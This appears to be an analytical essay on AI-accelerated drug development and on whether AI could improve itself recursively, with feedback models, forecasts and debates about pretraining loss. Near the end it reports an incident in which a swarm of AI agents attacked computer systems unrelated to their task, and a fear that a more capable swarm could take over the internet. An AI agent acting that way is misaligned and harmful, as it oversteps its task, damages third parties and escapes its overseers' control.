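In October, Anthropic's *Early progress on accelerating drug development with Claude* (2026) described work with six organizations. 龙's Chinese news report, *Anthropic全面杀入AI制药*, gives many of the figures. At Divergence Labs, which is developing a food-allergy drug, Claude generated about 35,000 antibody designs in roughly a month, almost on its own. At BigHat Biosciences, which has an automated laboratory, scientists and Claude tested about 1,010 variants of candidate drugs in ten weeks. The best variant bound to its target more than ten times as strongly as the original.

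At BigHat's pace, testing all of Divergence's designs would take almost seven years, which illustrates the bottleneck. Divergence doesn't have to wait that long because some methods screen thousands of antibodies at once, but they reveal less about each one.

The time savings on paperwork were much larger. At Enveda, Claude checked 1,061 pages of manufacturing documents, found all 11 problems that human reviewers had found, and flagged seven more. The reviewers' time fell from more than 25 hours to less than three. Claude also took four hours to draft a regulatory document that would normally take about three months. If such documents hold up a program, faster paperwork removes some of the delay that Kauderer-Abrams and Amodei both dislike, without changing the trial.

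Anthropic also bought Mithril Medicine, which Cody Tranbarger ran alone, with Claude handling many of its operations. Claude helped him coordinate contracts, logistics and experiments with 11 outside laboratories. In less than 18 months, he reportedly took a treatment for one of two rare childhood muscular dystrophies from an idea to experiments in mice, with encouraging early results. Anthropic says human trials could begin in late 2028 at the earliest.

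One success in mice is weak evidence that the treatment will work in children, since most drugs that help mice disappoint in people. It is more interesting that one person could run the program. If a thousand people could do the same, the number of programs might grow very quickly, at least until the outside laboratories were full. But even with Claude's help and Anthropic's money, going from mice to the first patient will take at least two more years.

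In September, Anthropic's *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats* (2026) introduced a laboratory the company had set up to find out whether general AI models can speed up discoveries such as CRISPR. With only high-level direction from scientists, Claude had found a new enzyme system next to a series of repeats in DNA. *Claude found a CRISPR-like enzyme system, and its job is still unknown* (Constantin, 2026) reports that an AI agent spotted the repeats by eye. The finding soon became controversial, according to *Anthropic's 'Claude-led' CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy* (Hunt, 2026).

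Claude noticed something odd and thought it worth pursuing, and Amodei expects AI geniuses to do this on a vast scale. But nobody knows yet what the enzyme system does, much as nobody knew what CRISPR did in 2002.

### What to look for by 2030

Even if powerful AI arrives in mid-2027, it will have existed for only three and a half years by the end of 2030. Amodei's prediction could still be right even if most of the diseases on his list are common then. Earlier signs of whether it is right would have to come from research and the first stages of drug development.

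| What to watch | For the claim | Against it |
|---|---|---|
| New tools | AI invents several a year that laboratories everywhere adopt | AI finds many curiosities but no widely used tool |
| Drugs entering human trials | Several times as many a year as in 2026 | A backlog of designs waiting for laboratories |
| Phase 2 success | Far above the usual 30% or so | Many more candidates, failing as often as before |
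| From idea to first patient | Routinely under two years | Still four years or more |
| Length of trials | Regulators accept reliable early markers for slow diseases | Every disease still needs its usual wait |

The Phase 2 success rate may be the most informative measure, because Phase 2 is where companies usually learn whether a drug works in patients. If 40 AI-designed drugs completed Phase 2 and succeeded at the usual rate, about 12 would pass. Twenty successes would be hard to attribute to luck, though companies might have chosen easier diseases. If the number of candidates rose tenfold but the success rate didn't rise, that would suggest that AI hadn't solved Scannell's problem.

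Approval of rentosertib by 2030 would be good news for patients, but neither approval nor failure would be much evidence about the compressed century, since Insilico designed the drug with the AI of several years ago. Anthropic's muscular dystrophy program is a better test of speed, because the company has given a date for the first human trial. The enzyme system can also be compared with CRISPR, which took 25 years to get from the first repeats to a programmable tool. In September 2030, four years will have passed since Claude's discovery.

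## Whether AI geniuses would stay near human genius or keep improving

In Amodei's 2024 essay, the AI geniuses start out somewhat better than the best human scientists, and he discusses the end of the compressed century, 5 to 10 years later, as if they were still only somewhat better. That would be an abrupt halt for a technology that went from struggling with high-school mathematics contests to solving a Millennium Prize problem in about two years.

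In footnote 10, he writes that powerful AI will probably help to build even more powerful AI, and that AI "will continue to get smarter quickly". But he says the effect will be smaller than readers might imagine, because marginal returns to intelligence diminish. Once experiments, data and institutions limit the pace of progress, a scientist far beyond Einstein's level gets little more done than an Einstein would.

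Some early readers were not persuaded. One objected that Amodei gives no argument that progress would stop near the level of top humans, and said AI might become radically smarter, faster and more numerous within those same years. When another reader pointed to footnote 10, the first replied that nobody can be confident that Amodei's bottlenecks cannot be bypassed, because AI would put more thought into each problem than civilization has ever put into anything.

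The two sides were partly answering different questions. One is whether AI's ability levels off, and the other is whether extra ability stops mattering. Footnote 10 is only about the second. Chess shows how the answers can differ. Programs overtook the best human players around the turn of the century and have improved enormously since. But under the Elo rating system, a player with a 400-point lead can expect to score about 91%, one with an 800-point lead 99%, and one with a 1,200-point lead 99.9%. Going from an 800-point lead to a 1,200-point lead therefore makes almost no difference against a grandmaster, although a program with those extra 400 points will usually beat one without them. If preventing Alzheimer's is like beating a grandmaster, slightly superhuman AI is enough and footnote 10 is right, but if it is more like beating another program, further improvement could matter a great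 deal.

### A model of AI that improves AI

Suppose AI does all AI research on a fixed stock of chips. Software efficiency is the amount of AI work those chips can do, so doubling it doubles the research workforce. Suppose also that each time the total research effort so far doubles, efficiency doubles *r* times.

To double efficiency once, the researchers must then multiply cumulative effort by 2^(1/*r*). Each doubling also takes 2^(1/*r*) times as much work as the one before it, because the easiest ideas go first. But the workforce has doubled in the meantime, so the time it takes changes by a factor of

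*2^(1/r) ÷ 2 = 2^(1/r − 1)*

With *r* = 2, each doubling takes 1.41 times as much work as the last, but the workforce has also doubled, so it takes only 0.71 times as long and progress speeds up. With *r* = 0.7, each doubling takes 2.69 times as much work and 1.35 times as long, so progress slows down even though the workforce keeps growing. The table assumes the first doubling takes six months.

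| *r* | Each doubling's length, compared with the last | Length of the tenth doubling | Time for all ten (a 1,000-fold gain) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.71 | 8 days | 20 months |
| 1.2 | 0.89 | 2 months | 3 years |
| 1 | 1 | 6 months | 5 years |
| 0.7 | 1.35 | 7 years | 27 years |

Epoch AI's *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?* sets out this model and shows that whenever *r* is above 1, efficiency reaches infinity in a finite time. With *r* = 2, efficiency would double infinitely many times in about 20.5 months. No real system does this, and Genewein and colleagues expect frictions to bend the curve into an S shape well before then. They don't know when, because AI has only just begun to automate AI research.

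The value of *r* therefore indicates whether progress speeds up at first, but not how far it goes. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) suggests that software alone could improve efficiency by up to 100,000 times, or about 17 doublings, starting from a model of the GPT-6 generation. If progress is equally likely to stall at any point, we should expect about eight doublings, a gain of roughly 300-fold.

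A gain in efficiency does not necessarily make AI smarter, because a developer can use a 300-fold gain to run 300 times as many copies of the same AI instead of training a better one. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) finds that an intelligence explosion requires both more copies and better ones. Each must add enough research to outpace the growing difficulty of finding new ideas, and whichever adds less sets the limit.

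### What the value of *r* might be

Nobody knows whether the true figure is above or below 1. *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* presents estimates for computer vision, reinforcement learning and language models. Much of the probability is above 1, but the ranges are wide and include 1, and the data on research effort and the resulting progress are poor.

These estimates also rely on a period when research effort and computing power grew together, so some of the progress that looks like the result of clever research may have come from larger clusters. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) makes this point and adds that the estimates measure how efficiently developers train models, whereas the number of AI researchers depends on how efficiently those models run.

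A more basic objection is that AI researchers need chips to test their ideas as well as to think of them. In the simple model, doubling the number of AI researchers doubles the research, even if they share the same machines for experiments. *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* (Tadepalli, 2026) uses Greenblatt's rule that software progress is proportional to labor^0.55 × computing power^0.45. Under that rule, twice as many researchers with no more computing power for experiments do only 1.46 times as much research. Each doubling of efficiency then takes 2^(1/*r* − 0.55) times as long as the last, so progress speeds up only if *r* is above about 1.8. Even at *r* = 2, which looked explosive in the table, each doubling takes 0.97 times as long as the last.

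AI researchers might get around the shortage. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* lists several ways, such as learning more from small experiments or working on ideas that need no experiments. Better software also reduces the compute each experiment needs. If that compute halved every time efficiency doubled, the threshold for *r* would fall back to 1. But some methods may work only in very large models, and developers can't discover those methods without very large training runs.

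### Human data and work that is hard to check

AI's ability could also level off because it learns so much from people. In *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Patel and Han (2026) trained small models using the published methods and text collections of each year from 2019 to 2025. They found that better data had made training 12 times as efficient, while better models had made it only 3.7 times as efficient. If the better data came from new human effort, AI that improves AI would have to wait for people to produce more such data.

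However, much of the improvement in data came from collecting and filtering existing text, and AI can do that work. The sample task published with TasteVal was this kind of job. The models in the experiment were also tiny. Their largest training runs used about a fifty-millionth of the computation used to train Grok 4.

Learning from human text doesn't by itself limit a model to human ability, because predicting what people write can require skills that the writers didn't need. For example, a paper might state that a 100-digit number is the product of two primes, and then give the primes. The writer only had to multiply them. A model that could reliably predict the primes from the product would have to factor the number, which is far harder.

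Work that is hard to check is a more serious obstacle. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) examined four measures of ability and found strong evidence of acceleration in three. The best fit for those three showed models that reason before answering improving two to three times as fast as earlier kinds. All three focus on mathematics and programming, where a computer can check the answers. The fourth measure, which allows a model only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, showed no acceleration, though Epoch AI had less data for it.

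People can usually recognize better work than they could do themselves, so AI that learns from human judges can become somewhat better than humans. A reader who could never write *Middlemarch* can still tell that it is better than most novels. But this works only while the judges can see the difference. If two proposals for a ten-year research program both look excellent to every expert, nobody can tell the AI which one was better until the ten years are up.

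### What happened in Go

Some AI systems have improved past the human level without stalling there. AlphaGo, a Google DeepMind program, began by learning from records of human games of Go, and in 2016 it beat Lee Sedol, one of the best players in the world. Its successor, AlphaGo Zero, was trained without human games. It started with random moves and played against itself, and after three days of training it won 100 games to none against the version that had beaten Lee. Its progress did not change noticeably when it reached the level of the best human players.

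Go suits this method unusually well because the rules clearly determine who won each game, and a computer can play millions of games cheaply. The proof checker Lean can determine just as clearly whether a proof is correct, which helps to explain why mathematics was the next field where AI overtook people. An AI biologist can't learn by playing against itself, because its ideas have to be tested on cells and patients. AI may therefore go far beyond human genius in some fields while staying close to it in others for years.

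Whether AI keeps getting smarter depends most on AI research, where results are easier to check than in biology but harder to check than in Go. Patel's 2026 debate with Greenblatt was largely about how much easier checking is. Greenblatt thinks developers can set their models thousands of small research problems, such as training a small language model on eight chips as quickly as possible. The score is a number, so the AI can measure partial progress, which a mathematician often can't. Improvements also tend to add up rather than interfere with each other.

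Patel countered that discovering the scaling laws changed the whole field but took a new way of looking at the problem, and that a score on small training runs would not obviously have rewarded the discovery. Greenblatt replied that machine learning is shallow compared with mathematics, since anyone can explain scaling laws in a few minutes. In his view, models mostly lack good intuition about the details of experiments, and that intuition is improving.

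Patel also asked why human researchers hadn't been quicker if intelligence was all they needed. Many of them were trying to get models to reason in 2022, but it worked only once they had far more computing power. Greenblatt answered that plentiful chips let researchers get away with bugs and bad settings. He thinks reasoning might have worked to some extent even with GPT-3. This is plausible, but it supports both sides. Careful AI researchers might need far fewer chips than people did, but past progress evidently depended heavily on growth in computing power, which the feedback model leaves out.

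### Forecasts of runaway improvement

Greenblatt's median forecast is that AI will automate AI research in about 2030 or 2031, and that four or five years' worth of progress will follow in a single year. AI would probably beat people at every job within about a year of that automation.

If effective computing power grows tenfold a year, as Genewein and colleagues estimate, four or five years of progress would multiply it by 10,000 to 100,000. Without new chips, software efficiency would have to double 13 to 17 times within the year to supply all of that gain. At their conservative figure of threefold growth a year, it now doubles about every seven and a half months. In the feedback model, if *r* is 2 and automation cuts the first doubling to three and a half months, the remaining doublings fit into the year. If *r* is 1, every doubling has to take only three to four weeks. The upper end of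 Greenblatt's forecast would require the whole 100,000-fold gain that *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* considers possible. New chips arriving during the year would help somewhat, but his median forecast still requires most of the uncertain quantities to turn out favorably.

Patel was initially a skeptic but changed his mind. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (2026), he wrote that AI was at most a couple of years from matching the best human AI researchers, and that by 2030 it would match the best experts in every field. He concedes that AI has not yet invented anything like group theory. But mathematicians want understanding more than a list of solved problems, while AI companies just want models that work better, so an AI that can only grind through well-defined problems is more useful to an AI company than to a mathematics department. In *Responding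 to objections to recursive self-improvement* (2026), Patel still agreed that models lack basic learning abilities and that this makes them less productive in ordinary jobs.

Ege Erdil, who now works at Google DeepMind, is more doubtful. In Patel (2026), *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, Erdil gave a 10% to 20% chance that within three years AI would improve explosively through software alone, while Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project put it above 50%. Erdil doesn't deny that the feedback exists, but he thinks the evidence is too weak for much confidence that it would continue through many tenfold gains. His median date for full automation is 2040, though he expects AI to be able to beat any video game on the Steam store by the end of 2027.

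Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark predicted a more than 60% chance that an AI will fully train its own successor by the end of 2028, according to Axios' *Behind the Curtain*. That would complete the loop in the feedback model, but *r* might still not be above 1. A company could automate all of its research and still find that each improvement takes longer than the last.

### Falling pretraining loss

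In November 2026, OpenAI published the most direct evidence on whether AI is leveling off. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026), by the company's chief scientist, argues that the key to understanding progress in AI is pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text it has not seen, before any reinforcement learning. The paper gives figures for OpenAI's models since GPT-3.5.

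*Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026), written for METR, analyzes the figures for 13 models, all tested on the same sample of OpenAI's own code. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that, which is 7.1 times as fast. If the loss is measured in natural logarithms, as is usual, the probability that a model gave to the correct next token rose by about 2% a year before that month and by 17% a year afterward.

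AI is not leveling off on this measure, but it is less clear why the loss began to fall so fast. gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, offers an explanation that doesn't involve help from AI. OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for about two years, and its president, Greg Brockman, described the model that appeared around March 2026 as two years of research coming to fruition at once. If gw is right, OpenAI was working through a backlog, and the loss should fall more slowly once it runs out. A backlog would be a poor explanation for faster progress that continued through 2027.

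Changes in the loss can also be a poor guide to changes in ability. Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) notes that the loss barely moved between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years in which models became enormously more useful. Lorica's *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (2026) points out that GPT-4o and o3 had about the same loss but scored 127 and 149 on an index of ability, largely because o3 had more reinforcement learning. Since ability rose steeply while the loss was almost flat, a steep fall in the loss doesn't have to mean an equally steep rise in ability. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) reports that two general indexes of ability show no comparable break. METR's tentative explanation is that models differ in how well they use additional output.

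The measurement is also in doubt. OpenAI admits its test sample is small, and the philosopher Toby Ord suspects the shape of the curve is an artifact. Anthropic published its own curve on December 4. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) calls loss an excellent research tool but a flawed basis for limiting AI, partly because it misses everything that reinforcement learning adds.

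### Whether AI caused the speedup

METR's autumn assessment of Anthropic credited AI with most of a doubling in the pace of progress. Cotra argues that AI must have made researchers far more than twice as fast to have this effect, because new ideas are only one source of progress and researchers also need chips to test them. She roughly estimates a tenfold speedup, partly because ideas get harder to find. Faster progress uses up the easy ideas sooner, so AI's contribution has to keep growing to maintain the new pace.

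The blogger nostalgebraist, in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a running thread begun in 2024, doubts that help from AI caused Anthropic's speedup. OpenAI's models began to improve about twice as fast in 2024, when the company introduced reasoning models. AI agents were still too weak then to assist with research. Anthropic's models did the same in late 2025. Each company sped up once, by a similar amount, so Anthropic may have got the benefits of large-scale reasoning training a year later. Tadepalli accepts that AI helped but attributes less than half of the speedup to it. If AI made Anthropic's researchers more productive, the company had good reason to buy them more chips, which would also have contributed. That argument rests on Anthropic's incentives, whereas METR saw internal records and was reportedly confident that faster growth in computing power did not explain the speedup.

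Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, breaks the feedback into three links and asks which ones the assessment strengthens:

- Better AI does more research work. The evidence for this became much stronger.
- More research work produces more total research, despite limited chips for experiments. A doubling of the pace rules out the view that extra labor is nearly useless without extra chips, but a shortage could still appear later.
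- More total research produces better AI. The evidence became slightly stronger.

Davidson concludes that AI will probably automate AI research sooner than he had thought, but that what happens afterward "could go either way". This seems right, although if Tadepalli is correct about the chips, the second link is weaker than Davidson suggests. Anthropic's doubling shows that AI can speed up AI research while people and computing power are still increasing. The feedback model covers what happens when progress depends on AI alone, and no company has reached that point. Even without an explosion, Davidson expects full automation to make progress two to three times as fast.

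### Whether Amodei has revised footnote 10

By September 2026, Amodei thought AI was progressing faster mainly because it was helping to build its successors. He called this recursive self-improvement and said it was starting to happen across the industry. He warned that it could make AI improve faster than people's ability to understand and control it.

Taken literally, this agrees with footnote 10, where he wrote in 2024 that AI would probably help create more powerful AI, as it was now doing. His claim that the effect would be limited was about progress outside AI, and the September essay gives no evidence that smarter models speed up cell division or patient enrollment. He should also expect high returns to intelligence in AI research, since its experiments run on computers and many finish in hours.

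But Amodei has changed his mind about how much self-improvement matters. He gave it only a footnote in 2024, but by 2026 it was one of his two reasons for slowing down the whole industry. The other was an incident in which a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked computer systems that had nothing to do with their task. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm might take over the internet. Slow experiments and a shortage of patients wouldn't hold back an attack like that, so the reasoning in footnote 10 works best for medicine, the subject he had in mind, and can't be a general rule about what smarter AI could do.

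The change could also make Amodei's "compressed century" prediction about medicine too cautious. If Greenblatt's median is right, AI would be only slightly better than the best scientists for about a year, and for most of the 5 to 10 years biologists would be working with AI far more capable than a country of Nobel laureates. Slow trials would still limit how fast medicine could advance, but Amodei expects AI to find ways around many bottlenecks, and a much smarter AI should find them sooner.

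AI might also stay near human genius because people decide to keep it there. Amodei wrote in 2024 that a tame future was good for society, because people can absorb only so much change at once. In November 2026 he proposed laws that would include "speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement". Such limits could produce something like the world of his first essay, with AI a little better than the best humans and people still in charge of its development. That world might not last long, though. In September he hoped that slowing down would gain "an extra year or two" before models reach critical levels of ability, and even the shortest version of his compressed century takes five years.
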